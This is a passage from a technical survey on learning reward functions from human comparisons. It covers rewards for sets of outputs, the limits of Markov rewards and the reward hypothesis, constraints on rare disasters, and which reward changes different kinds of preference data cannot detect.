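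In the third experiment, on fiction, groups of five brought the mix of genres closer to an even spread. Divergence from this spread, where zero is perfect, fell from 0.170 to 0.142 with one method and from 0.125 to 0.050 with the other. GPT-4o's quality scores, on a 14-point scale, rose slightly with both.

The researchers built the preferred groups in these training sets to be varied, without having people judge variety. In the fiction experiment, the preferred stories also came from a newer model than the rejected ones. The experiments show that training on groups can make a model's outputs more varied, but not how well overseers could supply the comparisons.

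Comparing groups of answers can also help by averaging out errors in the labels. Wang and colleagues trained a model on general instructions, labelling a larger model's answers as better than a smaller model's. These labels are right on average but wrong for some prompts, and groups did better than single answers. When GPT-4o compared the groups and supplied the labels instead, groups had no advantage. The quality of an answer to an ordinary instruction doesn't depend on the other answers in its group, so grouping doesn't help once the labels are right.

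Even when the overseer wants variety, the formula is limited because the label applies to a group but the score is still an average of scores for single answers. If 7 turns up more often in rejected groups, training makes 7 less likely. Comparisons of single digits would do that too, though less efficiently. Suppose instead that every preferred group contains three different digits, every rejected group repeats one digit three times, and all ten digits are equally common on both sides. The average score is then the same on both sides whatever scores the digits have, so the best fit leaves the model unchanged. The formula cannot represent the overseer's preference, even though that preference is perfectly consistent.

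### Rewards for sets of runs

Hamid, Orney and colleagues (2025), in *Polychromic Objectives for Reinforcement Learning*, define the kind of objective that would be needed. A function $f$ scores a set of $n$ runs of the same policy. The objective is new only if there is no score $g$ for single runs such that

$$\mathbb{E}\left[f(\omega^1, \dots, \omega^n)\right] = \mathbb{E}\left[g(\omega)\right]$$

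for every policy. If $f$ is the average return of the set, $g$ is simply the return, and the problem is ordinary reinforcement learning. The chance that two random digits differ, on the other hand, is $1 - \sum_d p_d^2$, where $p_d$ is the probability of digit $d$. This contains squares of the probabilities, while the average of a single-digit score, $\sum_d p_d\, g(d)$, does not.

Hamid and colleagues multiply the average return of four runs by the fraction of them that differ in kind, and give all four runs the same credit. They tested this on small grid worlds in which an agent follows instructions such as fetching a ball from another room. Two runs counted as different if they visited different sets of rooms. On one group of tasks, their method succeeded 63.2% of the time, against 33.4% for the standard algorithm they had modified and 56.0% for the best alternative. On another group,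 it succeeded 47.0% of the time, slightly below the best alternative's 47.8%. In a separate task, finding triangles in a graph, their method found more distinct triangles than the standard algorithm but gave slightly fewer valid answers.

Later work applies the idea to language models. *Poly-EPO* (2026) keeps the shared credit, while *SPIRAL* (2026) credits each answer with the average score of the sets it belongs to. Mahajan, Zhang and Pacchiano (2026), in *Learning Stratified Policies for Inference-Time Objectives*, point out that independent attempts from even a perfectly varied policy tend to repeat approaches. If a problem has five equally likely approaches, five independent attempts cover all of them only $5!/5^5$ of the time, or 3.84%. They therefore train five policies together and take one answer from each. The share of sudoku puzzles with at least one correct answer in five rose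 from 74.2% to 80.3%.

In all of this work the researchers chose the measure of success or variety themselves, so the learner did not have to infer it from an overseer. But people can compare sets directly. In a study in *It's Never Too Late* (2026), participants saw two grids of four images and chose the more varied one. The researchers used the answers to evaluate image generators, not to train them. Judges who see one output at a time can't provide this information, as *Hacking Generative Perplexity* (2026) notes, because a model that always gives the same good answer looks excellent to them. This limitation matters because standard preference training often makes answers less varied, according to *Diverse Preference Optimization* (2025).

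### What a reward function cannot represent

Much of reinforcement learning assumes the *reward hypothesis*, which says that any goal amounts to maximizing the expected sum of a single numerical reward. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, tested it by first asking what a task is. They considered three answers:

- A set of acceptable policies, all of which must have higher values than the rest.
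- An ordering of policies, which may leave some pairs unranked.
- An ordering of trajectories of a fixed length, which may also be partial.

They then asked whether a *Markov* reward function, which depends only on the current step, could produce the required values or returns. For each type of task, they found cases where no such function can.

Suppose a coding agent works on two kinds of task, and its actions do not affect how often each kind comes up. It can use an old debugging tool or a new one. To compare the tools, the overseer wants it to use the new tool on one kind of task and the old tool on the other, and doesn't mind which way round. Let $u_o$ and $u_n$ be what the old and new tools contribute to a policy's value on the first kind of task, and $v_o$ and $v_n$ what they contribute on the second. The two acceptable policies then have the same total value as the two unacceptable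 ones:

$$J^{on} + J^{no} = (u_o + v_n) + (u_n + v_o) = (u_o + v_o) + (u_n + v_n) = J^{oo} + J^{nn}$$

If both acceptable policies had higher values than both unacceptable ones, the left side would be larger than the right. So no reward function of this kind can separate the acceptable policies from the unacceptable ones.

The argument also works with the roles reversed. An overseer who wants two groups of customers to get the same treatment, whichever treatment that is, wants $oo$ and $nn$ to rank above $on$ and $no$. In a similar example from Abel and colleagues, an agent on a grid should always move in the same direction, but any of the four is acceptable. A reward can favour a particular direction, such as north, but not consistency itself.

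These cases are not especially rare in small environments. Abel and colleagues devised an efficient procedure that finds a suitable reward function or shows that none exists. They ran it on random sets of acceptable policies, mostly in environments with four states and three actions. In nearly all settings, some sets had no suitable reward function, and the proportion without one grew as the acceptable policies became less alike. Random sets may not resemble what real overseers want, so the proportions are weak evidence of how often such cases arise in practice.

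### Remembering what happened earlier

In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023) reply by asking which preferences a reward should represent. David Abel and Will Dabney co-wrote both papers, and the results are compatible. The earlier paper finds preferences that no Markov reward fits, and the later one identifies which assumptions those preferences violate.

One of the earlier counterexamples involves two policies that differ only in a state they never reach. Abel and colleagues let the overseer prefer one of them, and no reward can express that preference. Bowling and colleagues assume instead that preferences between policies follow from preferences between the distributions of histories they produce. The two policies produce the same distribution, so neither can be better. This seems right if the state is unreachable. An overseer who worries about what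 the agent would do in that state presumably thinks the agent might reach it, and the model of the environment should include that possibility.

The two-tool task needs a different reply. Bowling and colleagues start from the four axioms that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern used to justify maximizing expected utility. *Completeness* says that for every pair of options, either one is preferred or the two are equally good. *Transitivity* rules out cycles of preference. *Independence* says that if A is at least as good as B, this remains true when each is mixed with the same third option in the same proportion. *Continuity* says that if B ranks between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.

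A preference that satisfies these axioms gives every history $h$ a utility $u(h)$. The reward for a further step $t$ can then be the change in utility:

$$r(t; h) = u(h \cdot t) - u(h)$$

where $h \cdot t$ is the history with the new step added. These rewards sum to the right total, but each of them may depend on everything that has happened so far. Bowling and colleagues prove that a Markov reward is enough if and only if the preference also satisfies a fifth axiom. Roughly, an earlier step may scale down the strength of a preference between two continuations, as discounting does, but may not otherwise change it. The two-tool task breaks this axiom because the better tool for the second kind of task depends on which tool the agent used for the first.

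The remedy is to add the history to the state. If the agent's state includes the tool it used last time, a reward of 1 for using the other tool represents the overseer's wish exactly. But the number of possible histories grows quickly. Twenty choices between two tools give more than a million.

This remedy also requires both choices to fall within one episode. If each episode is a single task, its history never contains both. The average of any score for the whole trajectory would then be a sum of separate contributions from each kind of task, and the argument that rules out a Markov reward would rule out this score too. The overseer would have to treat a longer period, such as a month of work, as one episode. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) does something similar for language models. It trains a model to write several answers in one response and rewards it for how many are correct, so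 an ordinary reward can score the whole set as a single trajectory.

Whether a preference for random digits violates independence also depends on what counts as an outcome. Suppose an overseer considers "always 3" and "always 7" equally good but prefers an even mixture of the two. If each digit is a separate outcome, this violates independence, because mixing two equally good options should not produce a better one. If the outcome is a record of 100 digits, there may be no violation, because the overseer prefers varied records and the mixture makes them more likely.

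A longer record does not always help. Suppose a program will award a single prize, once, to one of two equally deserving people. Tossing a coin seems fairer than always choosing the first person, but either way one person wins. To represent this preference, the record would have to include how the program chose the winner.

### Several rewards and limits on averages

These wishes can also be represented by giving each step several rewards. Miura (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*, calls a policy acceptable if its value under each reward reaches a set minimum. In a two-state version of the problem, the second action earns 1 under the first reward and −1 under the second, while the first action earns nothing. The minimums are 2 and −8, so a policy's discounted total under the first reward must lie between 2 and 8. Always using the second action gives 10 and never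 using it gives 0. The two policies that use it in only one state fall between the limits, as required.

Miura proves that this works for any set of acceptable deterministic policies, provided none of them has the same expected visits to states and actions as an unacceptable one. The method may need as many rewards as there are unacceptable policies. An unacceptable randomized policy can still meet the limits. In the two-tool example, an agent that tosses a coin before each task would meet them on average, but it would use the same tool on both kinds of task half the time.

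Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, compare 17 ways of stating an objective and work out, for every pair, whether one can represent every ordering of policies that the other can. An important difference is whether a nonlinear function applies before or after averaging:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[f(G(\omega))\right] \qquad \text{or} \qquad f\left(\mathbb{E}\left[G(\omega)\right]\right)$$

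The first form uses $f$ to change the score of each trajectory, then averages over trajectories to score the policy. With a suitable $f$ and reward, it can represent any objective that scores whole trajectories and averages the scores. The second form can also represent thresholds on probabilities. For example, an overseer might want a result to happen at least half the time, but not care whether it happens more often than that. No score for single trajectories can represent this preference, because a score high enough to make the result worth seeking would make it worth seeking every time.

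Subramani and colleagues prove that if $f$ can combine the averages of many rewards, the second form can represent any numerical objective that depends only on how likely each trajectory is. This requires a separate reward for every combination of state, action and next state, or 400 rewards for ten states and four actions. They suspect that nobody can optimize the most general of the 17 forms in practice. They also note that many reward-learning methods assume a Markov reward from the start.

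In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) describe rewards as a language whose meaning is the preferences between policies that it represents. On this view, the reward hypothesis is one choice of language among several. They list risk-sensitive and constrained objectives as examples that can represent more than a Markov reward can.

### A limit on disasters

The distinction between penalties and limits matters most for rare disasters. Suppose an overseer is choosing between two policies for a coding agent. The medium policy does work worth 10 per task and causes one disaster per 1,000 tasks. The fast policy does work worth 19 per task and causes ten disasters per 1,000 tasks. If each disaster subtracts 1,000 from the return, both policies have an average return of 9 per task.

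An overseer who prefers the medium policy may simply think a disaster deserves a larger penalty. With a penalty of 2,000, the medium policy has a value of 8 and the fast one a value of −1, so an ordinary reward can represent the preference. The probability of a disaster is itself an average over trajectories, so a penalty can give it any fixed weight.

The overseer may instead want a limit of two disasters per 1,000 tasks, and as much work as possible within it. Adding a slow policy, which causes no disasters, shows the difference:

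| Policy | Disasters per 1,000 tasks | Work per task | Value if a disaster costs 1,000 | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0 | 9 | 9 | Yes |
| Medium | 1 | 10 | 9 | Yes |
| Fast | 10 | 19 | 9 | No |

The medium policy should now rank first. It ranks above the slow policy only if the penalty is less than 1,000, so that one unit of extra work outweighs a one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster, and above the fast policy only if the penalty is more than 1,000. No penalty can meet both conditions, because the medium policy has the same averages as a random choice that picks the slow policy nine times in ten and the fast one otherwise, and the value of a mixture can't exceed that of its better part.

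A penalty can sometimes still lead to the right policy. If the medium policy did work worth 11, it would rank first under any penalty between about 889 and 2,000. But the right penalty depends on the circumstances. Suppose the overseer chose 900 and conditions then changed so that the medium policy caused three disasters per 1,000 tasks. The fast policy would now have the highest value, at 10, although it exceeds the limit five times over. Abel and colleagues prove a related general result, that a task may have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them.

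An overseer who would accept no increase in disasters for any amount of extra work violates a different condition, continuity. In the table, any penalty above 1,000 gives the desired order of slow, medium, fast. But if another policy did work worth 10 with one disaster per billion tasks, the penalty would have to exceed a billion, and no finite penalty is large enough for every such case. Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, represent such preferences with two rewards in strict order of priority, where the second only breaks ties. They show that the best policies then keep many convenient properties of the best policies for a single reward, but not when the overseer sets limits instead.

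An overseer may also dislike unpredictability itself. Bowling and colleagues describe an agent that first receives 0 or 1 at random and then chooses to receive 0 or 1. Always choosing 1 gives an average total of 1.5 with a variance of 0.25. Choosing the opposite of the first number always gives a total of 1, with no variance. If the objective subtracts more than twice the variance from the average, the second policy is better, but the agent can follow it only if it remembers the first number. If the state includes that number, an ordinary reward can make this policy optimal.

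Policy comparisons can reveal that an overseer wants a limit, at least if the overseer knows the disaster rates. But a learner may misread this preference if it treats the answers as being about differences in value, as Lazzati and Metelli's does. Suppose the overseer compares the medium policy equally often with the slow one and with the fast one, and always prefers the medium. The best-fitting rewards under the Bradley-Terry model predict that the medium policy beats the fast one 94% of the time but the slow one only 43% of the time. A learner that relied on this fit would choose the slow policy, even though the overseer rejected it in every comparison.

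## What each kind of comparison reveals about the reward

From here on, we assume that the overseer's wishes fit a Markov reward, unlike some of those just described, and that the learner can ask any number of questions. Even then, several rewards may fit every answer. Lazzati and Metelli call the set of these rewards the *feasible set*. Each new answer either shrinks this set or leaves it unchanged. The problem of identification is to determine how large the set remains once the learner has the answers to all questions of a given kind.

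A large feasible set is not a problem if every reward in it leads to the same decision. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) therefore ask which changes to a reward are undetectable from a given kind of data, and which do not affect the decision. The data are good enough if no undetectable change affects the decision.

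Suppose an agent chooses once between a safe option worth 4 and a gamble that leads to outcome X or outcome Y with equal chance. The reward (10, 0) makes X worth 10 and Y worth 0. The table shows four rewards an overseer might have. The gamble is the better policy whenever its expected value is above 4.

| Reward (X, Y) | Single runs, best first | Gamble's value if X has a chance of 0.5 | Gamble's value if X has a chance of 0.2 |
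|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 0) | X, safe, Y | 5 | 2 |
| (7, 0) | X, safe, Y | 3.5 | 1.4 |
| (5, 5) | X and Y tied, safe | 5 | 5 |
| (0, 10) | Y, safe, X | 5 | 8 |

An error-free judge of single runs gives the same answers under (10, 0) and (7, 0), although the gamble is the right choice only under the first. An error-free judge of policies gives the same answers under (10, 0), (5, 5) and (0, 10), because the gamble is worth 5 under all three. But if the chance of X later falls to 0.2, the gamble is worth 2, 5 and 8 respectively, so the right choice depends on which reward the overseer has.

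### Changes that comparisons may not detect

The value of the gamble depends on its outcome, so the reward function $R(s, a, s')$ must take the next state $s'$ as well as the state and the action. Skalse and colleagues also discount later rewards. A reward $t$ steps into the episode counts $\gamma^t$ times as much as an immediate one, where $\gamma$ is between 0 and 1.

The simplest change is *positive scaling*, which multiplies every reward by the same positive number. It never changes which of two returns or two values is higher.

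*Potential shaping* moves reward from one time to another. It uses a function $\Phi$, the potential, which attaches a number to each state and is zero for states that end the episode:

$$R'(s, a, s') = R(s, a, s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Each step collects the potential of the state it enters and pays back the potential of the state it leaves. For the coding agent, a potential of 2 for states in which the code compiles would add a bonus of 2 for getting it to compile, if we ignore the discount, and take the bonus back when the code stops compiling or the task ends. Over a whole trajectory, everything cancels except the potential of the first state:

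$$G'(\omega) = G(\omega) - \Phi(s_0)$$

If every starting state has the same potential $k$, the shaping is *k-initial*. All returns then fall by $k$, so no comparison of whole trajectories can detect the shaping. If the starting states have different potentials, shaping can change how a run on an easy bug compares with a run on a hard one. It still lowers every policy's value by the same amount, as long as the policies share the same mix of starting states.

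*Redistribution over next states* moves reward between the possible results of an action while keeping the average the same:

$$\mathbb{E}_{s' \sim p(\cdot \mid s, a)}\left[R'(s, a, s')\right] = \mathbb{E}_{s' \sim p(\cdot \mid s, a)}\left[R(s, a, s')\right]$$

Going from (10, 0) to (5, 5) is a redistribution when X and Y are equally likely. If X instead has probability 0.2, the change is not a redistribution, because the average rises from 2 to 5. The other two changes do not depend on the transition probabilities in this way.

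The reward for a step that can never happen may also take any value. No data from the environment can reveal it, and it makes no difference there.

### What an error-free judge of runs leaves out

An error-free judge reveals which of two returns is higher but not by how much. In the gamble, any reward that places X above 4 and Y below it fits the judge's answers. This ordinal information is enough to choose between policies when each action has a fixed result, but often not when results depend on chance.

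How precisely comparisons determine the reward depends on the environment. For comparisons of trajectory segments, Skalse and colleagues prove that scaling the reward by a positive constant is always undetectable. They also prove that, apart from changes to the rewards of impossible steps, every undetectable change keeps single steps in the same order and leaves zero rewards at zero. In some environments, scaling is the only undetectable change, while in others every change that meets these conditions is undetectable. For comparisons of whole trajectories, they prove that positive scaling and k-initial shaping are undetectable, but they don't determine exactly which other changes are.

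Longer runs can reveal more because they add several rewards together. Suppose each episode offers the choice between the gamble and the safe option twice, with no discount. Some runs will take the gamble both times and get X once and Y once. Under (10, 0), such a run returns 10 and beats a run that takes the safe option twice, which returns 8. Under (7, 0), it returns 7 and loses. The judge still compares only runs, but the answer now shows which policy is better. A batch comparison can show the same thing with short episodes if the judge compares two gamble runs, one that gets X and one that gets Y, with two safe runs.

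Longer runs usually don't help with language models, because many training methods treat each prompt as a separate episode. In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Whitfill and Slocum (2025) describe a model that corrects a dangerous medical error on one prompt, an improvement worth 100. A rival model writes slightly better replies to two other prompts, each improvement worth 0.2. The rival wins on two of the three prompts but is much worse overall. Whitfill and Slocum prove that no algorithm can always pick the overseer's favourite from an arbitrary set of models if it learns only which of two replies to the same prompt is better. The overseer's preferences between models depend on how much each prompt matters, and these comparisons don't include that information.

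### What a judge's mistakes reveal

As in the earlier example of a rare large payoff, a judge whose mistakes follow the Bradley-Terry model provides more information than one who never errs. With unlimited repetitions of each question, the learner can find the exact probability of each answer and turn it back into a difference in return:

$$G(\omega^1) - G(\omega^2) = \ln \frac{P(\omega^1 \succ \omega^2)}{1 - P(\omega^1 \succ \omega^2)}$$

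Under (10, 0), outcome X beats the safe option in 99.75% of answers, which corresponds to a difference of 6. Under (7, 0), it does so in 95.3%, which corresponds to a difference of 3. The learner can therefore tell the two rewards apart and choose the right policy under each.

Skalse and colleagues prove that comparisons of whole trajectories with this kind of noise determine the reward up to k-initial shaping. Comparisons of segments determine it completely, except for the rewards of impossible steps. Segments reveal more because a segment can end after shaping has added a potential to the agent's reward and before it has subtracted it. The result for segments assumes that the judge will compare segments of any length, including a single step with an empty segment. If all the segments have the same length, a constant added to the reward of every step cancels out, so the comparisons cannot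 reveal it. Determining the scale of the reward also requires knowing how noisy the judge is.

In principle, comparisons of policies add nothing to unlimited noisy comparisons of runs if the noise model is right. A learner who knows the transition probabilities and the reward up to k-initial shaping can calculate which of any two policies has the higher value. The case for asking about policies directly must therefore rest on doubts about the noise model or on practical limits to the number of answers.

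Skalse and colleagues warn that their result relies heavily on the precise form of the noise. Suppose the true reward is 10 for X and 0 for Y, but one answer in ten is random, as Christiano and colleagues assumed. X then beats the safe option 94.8% of the time, and the safe option beats Y 93.4% of the time. A learner that applies the plain Bradley-Terry formula to these two figures will put X 2.90 above the safe option instead of 6, and Y 2.65 below it instead of 4. It will still prefer the gamble if X and Y are equally likely. But if X had a chance of 0.45, the gamble would be worth 4.5, more than the safe option's 4, and the learner would put it 0.15 below the safe option. Direct comparisons of X with Y could expose the problem, because the learner would predict that X wins 99.6% of the time and it would actually win 95%.

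The error can be far larger when both comparisons are easy to judge. Whitfill and Slocum point out that almost everyone prefers a reply without an obvious spelling mistake to the same reply with one, and accurate medical advice to dangerous advice. If both preferences are close to unanimous, the Bradley-Terry model treats the two improvements as about equally important. They add that real datasets usually contain only one answer for each pair of replies, so they don't show how often people would disagree about that pair. A reward model can pool the answers to similar pairs, but the result then depends on whether it treats the right pairs as similar.

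Their remedy is to ask directly how large the difference is. Five people judged more than 25,000 pairs of replies and stated how much they would pay to get the better one. They reported that this took 6–10% longer than just choosing. Whitfill and Slocum then trained one model on the amounts and another on the choices alone. On new pairs, the first model's squared error in predicting the amounts was 56% lower. Some advantage was likely, since that model had trained on the same kind of answer it had to predict. The payments were also hypothetical. Still, the size of the gap suggests that the choices did not contain the strength of preference in the form that the Bradley-Terry model assumes.

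They also found that the distribution of the amounts was more sharply peaked than a logistic curve, and took this as evidence against the Bradley-Terry model. This argument is weaker, because the model describes the errors in judging one pair, and the true differences between pairs could have any distribution.

Alternatively, people may judge something other than the sum of the rewards, such as whether a clip ends in a promising position, or its *regret*, the amount by which its actions fell short of the best available ones. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026) notes that a model based on regret has better identification properties than one based on the reward within the clip.

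### What comparisons of policies reveal

Comparing averages reveals sizes without relying on mistakes. Suppose an overseer can compare any *lotteries* over trajectories, which are random draws whose probabilities the learner chooses. The learner can offer a choice between the safe option and a lottery that gives X with probability $q$ and Y otherwise, then vary $q$ until the overseer is indifferent. Under (10, 0) this happens at $q = 0.4$, and under (7, 0) at about 0.57. Skalse and colleagues prove that an overseer's preferences over all lotteries determine the reward up to k-initial shaping and positive scaling. This is the Markov-reward version of von Neumann and Morgenstern's result that preferences over lotteries determine a utility function up to its zero point and unit.

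Comparing policies gives less information, because the policies available in an environment do not generate every lottery. If the gamble gives X or Y with equal probability, a policy can choose it more or less often but cannot get X more often than Y. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2023) determined exactly what policy comparisons leave unknown about the reward, a problem the earlier paper had left for future work. They assume finitely many states and actions, with every state reachable. Under these assumptions, two rewards rank all policies in the same order if and only if some combination of potential shaping, positive scaling and redistribution over next states turns one into the other.

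In the gamble example, the order of policies depends only on whether the gamble's average is above or below 4, so (20, 0) gives the same order as (10, 0). With a third option worth nothing, the overseer could compare the safe option with policies that take the gamble with probability $q$ and the worthless option otherwise. If the overseer is indifferent at $q = 0.8$ and the safe option is worth 4, the gamble's average must be 5. Even then, no comparison of policies would show how much X and Y each contribute to that average.

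These results assume unlimited data and set aside the reward of steps that can never happen. For the noisy comparisons, they also assume that the learner knows the judge's noise exactly:

| What the learner knows | Changes to the reward that it cannot detect |
|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry comparisons of segments of any length | None |
| Bradley-Terry comparisons of whole trajectories | k-initial shaping |
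| Preferences between all lotteries over trajectories | k-initial shaping and positive scaling |
| Error-free order of whole trajectories | k-initial shaping, positive scaling and, in many environments, much more |
| Error-free order of policies in one environment | Any potential shaping, positive scaling and redistribution |

If the overseer's judgements of policies are noisy in the way Lazzati and Metelli's Bradley-Terry version assumes, unlimited answers also reveal how much two policies differ in value, which determines the reward's scale. Shaping and redistribution remain undetectable because they do not change those differences.

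A learner needs only the order of policies to choose among them in the same environment. Knowing just the best policy is not enough, because training often stops before finding it, and the reward should still correctly rank the policies that training does find. The numerical distance between two rewards is a poor guide to whether they rank policies alike. Multiplying a reward by 100 moves it far from the original but leaves the order of policies unchanged. A very small reward and its negative are close together but rank policies in opposite orders. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) uses a distance that removes the effects of shaping, redistribution and scaling before comparing rewards, and is zero exactly when two rewards put policies in the same order.

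### When the environment changes

The undetectable changes are harmless only while the transition probabilities stay the same. For the coding agent, these probabilities could change whenever its developers update the underlying model or give it a different codebase, because either would change the chance that a retry works. In the example, the rewards (10, 0), (5, 5) and (0, 10) rank the policies the same way when the chance of X is 0.5, but they rank the gamble differently when that chance falls to 0.2.

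Two rewards that give a gamble the same value can disagree after even a small change in the environment. The reward (155, −145) also makes the gamble worth 5 at equal chances, but only 2 if the chance of X falls to 0.49. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that wherever the old and new transition probabilities differ, a redistribution that was undetectable in the old environment can give an action any average reward in the new one. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that a learner whose data cannot reveal redistribution is therefore not guaranteed to find the best policy once the transition probabilities change, even slightly.

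They illustrate this with an agent on a slippery grid. When it tries to move right, it is equally likely to go straight right, up and right, or down and right, and the other directions work the same way. One possible reward gives 1 for any move to the right, −1 for any move to the left and 0 for straight up or down. Another gives −1 for moving straight right and 2 for moving diagonally right, with the signs reversed on the left. On average, both rewards give 1 for trying to go right and −1 for trying to go left. If the grid stops being slippery, the first reward still favours going right, but the second favours going left.

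These theorems describe the worst case, which often requires extreme rewards. Suppose the learner knows that every outcome is worth between 0 and 10, and that the gamble was worth 5 on average when X had a 0.5 chance. If the chance of X drops to 0.49, the gamble must still be worth between 4.9 and 5.1. It stays the better choice as long as the chance of X is between 0.4 and 0.6. Small changes in the environment are much less of a problem if the learner can put sensible limits on the reward.

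Another way to limit the problem is to assume that the reward depends only on the state and the action, as Lazzati and Metelli do. Skalse and Abate point out that redistribution alone then cannot change the reward. But some of the same ambiguity can return through shaping. Suppose the agent receives the reward for X or Y one step later, on leaving that state, so that the reward does not depend on the next state. Giving X a potential of 5 and Y a potential of −5 makes the reward on leaving either state 5 and, with no discount, adds nothing on average to the reward for the step before. The rewards (10, 0) and (5, 5) therefore still put all policies in the same order.

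Potential shaping can also mislead a learner if the discount changes. In another of Skalse and Abate's examples, an agent can reach a final state directly or through another state. With $\gamma = 0.9$, adding 900 to the reward for the first leg of the longer route and subtracting 1,000 from the second leaves the route's total discounted reward unchanged, because the later 1,000 is discounted to 900. With $\gamma = 0.89$, it is discounted to 890, so the longer route gains 10. Scaling up both numbers would increase this gain without limit.

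Learning from demonstrations has the same limitation. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) proves that, under its model of how an agent chooses, the observed frequencies of the agent's actions are enough to determine the difference in value between any two policies. The exact reward matters only for purposes such as predicting what would happen under different transition probabilities or a different discount. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) proves a similar result. Both results hold because the rewards that fit the data differ by terms that shift every policy's value equally.

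### Combining different comparisons

Error-free comparisons of runs and of policies miss different information about the reward. Comparing runs can distinguish (10, 0) from (0, 10), which comparing policies at equal chances cannot do. To distinguish (10, 0) from (7, 0), we can compare policies but not single runs. Skalse and colleagues prove that when two sources of data each provide information the other lacks, combining them leaves less ambiguity about the reward than using either alone.

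The combination may still not narrow down the reward enough for a particular purpose. Suppose an overseer prefers X to the safe option, the safe option to Y, and the gamble to the safe option when X and Y are equally likely. The rewards (10, 0) and (10, 3.9) both fit these answers. If the chance of X falls to 0.2, the gamble is worth 2 under the first reward and 5.12 under the second, so the right choice is still unknown.

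Comparing the same two policies in several environments reveals more about the reward. If the overseer prefers the gamble whenever the chance of X is above 0.4 and the safe option whenever it is below, then X's reward is 1.5 times as far above the safe option's as Y's is below it. This determines the rewards of all three outcomes except for the zero point and the unit. Changing the environment has in effect given the learner the missing lotteries. Skalse and colleagues likewise suggest using data from several environments, because most of the data sources they studied leave similar parts of the reward undetermined when the data come from only one.

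Even comparing policies in every possible environment does not always reveal everything about the reward. Skalse and Abate give a counterexample in which an action earns 1 if it leads to one state and 0.5 if it leads to another, and all other rewards are zero. Swapping the 1 and the 0.5 leaves the order of policies the same whatever the transition probabilities, because the action's average reward is positive either way and there is no other nonzero reward to compare it with. Comparing lotteries over trajectories would reveal the difference. For example, the overseer could choose between a certain reward of 0.5 and a gamble that pays either 1 or nothing.

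Simulations also support combining sources. *MAVRL* (2026) tested a method that learns from several types of feedback in grid worlds and continuous-control tasks. Combining all the types gave the best results overall, both for recovering the reward and for the resulting policy. The advantage remained when the total amount of feedback was held constant, so it did not come simply from having more data.

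### Making decisions with an incomplete answer

A learner often has to act while several rewards still fit the data. Under Skalse and colleagues' criterion, the data are insufficient if at least two of these rewards lead to different decisions. Lazzati and Metelli instead measure how much reward a wrong decision could lose. Suppose there are two actions and two possible rewards. Under one reward, the first action is worth 1 and the second is worth 0. Under the other, the first is worth 0.9 and the second is worth 1. The learner can't tell which action is best, but it can lose at most 0.1 by choosing the first.

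To calculate such limits, they use the fact that value is a linear function of the reward. Let $d^\pi_h(s,a)$ be the *visit frequency*, the probability that policy $\pi$ is in state $s$ and takes action $a$ at step $h$. Then

$$J^\pi(r;p) = \sum_{h,s,a} d^\pi_h(s,a)\, r_h(s,a)$$

and a judgement that $\pi_2$ is at least as good as $\pi_1$ becomes a linear constraint on the reward:

$$\sum_{h,s,a} \left(d^{\pi_1}_h(s,a) - d^{\pi_2}_h(s,a)\right) r_h(s,a) \le 0$$

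A comparison of two trajectories has the same form, except that each visit frequency is 1 for a step the trajectory took and 0 for any other. Each answer restricts the possible rewards to one side of a flat boundary in reward space.

In the gamble, suppose X and Y are each worth between 0 and 10. Preferring X to the safe option means $X \ge 4$, preferring the safe option to Y means $Y \le 4$, and preferring the gamble as a policy means $0.5X + 0.5Y \ge 4$. The rewards that satisfy all of these constraints form a four-sided region with corners at (4, 4), (8, 0), (10, 0) and (10, 4).

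Now suppose the learner has to estimate the gamble's value minus the safe option's if X had a chance of 0.2. The lowest possible difference is −2.4, at (8, 0), and the highest is 1.2, at (10, 4). If the learner guesses the midpoint, −0.6, it will be off by at most 1.8. If it instead used an arbitrary reward from the region, it could be off by as much as 3.6. If the overseer also said that the safe option was better at the new chance, the highest possible difference would fall to 0, and the new midpoint, −1.2, would be off by at most 1.2.

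Lazzati and Metelli's algorithm, Rob-ReL, does this calculation for larger problems. It estimates the visit frequencies from recorded runs of each policy by counting how often each state and action occurs at each step. It then searches for the lowest and highest differences in value, $m$ and $M$, among rewards consistent with the feedback. Its estimate is $(M+m)/2$, and its worst-case error is $(M-m)/2$. The algorithm also accepts demonstrations by someone whose policy is close to the best, but it then has to explore the demonstrator's environment to learn the transition probabilities.

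They prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, finite data add no more than $\epsilon$ to the worst-case error if the learner has about

$$\tilde{O}\left(\frac{S A H^5}{\epsilon^2 \xi^2} \log\frac{1}{\delta}\right)$$

recorded runs of each policy, where $S$ is the number of states, $A$ the number of actions and $H$ the number of steps. The symbol $\tilde{O}$ leaves out constants and slowly growing factors. The number $\xi$ measures the room inside the feasible set: some reward must satisfy every constraint with at least that much to spare. If an overseer calls two policies exactly equal, the resulting pair of constraints leaves no room, and the guarantee does not apply.

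Doubling the episode length $H$ multiplies the bound by 32, and halving $\epsilon$ multiplies it by 4. The bound is on the number of recorded runs, not the number of questions to the overseer, and the theorem assumes the overseer answers correctly. As with Zhang and colleagues' bound on batch size, the number of runs needed in practice may be much smaller.

The road simulation used to test Rob-ReL has three lanes, and each position on the road holds a ball, a square, a triangle or nothing. At each of five steps, the agent tries to move left, stay in its lane or move right, but sometimes fails. A simulated overseer called Alice values balls at 0.7, squares at 0.1 and triangles at 0.2. The learner knows that her reward depends only on these objects, but not how much she values each one. It has to estimate how much more she would value always trying to move right than always trying to move left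 (the true difference is 0.39).

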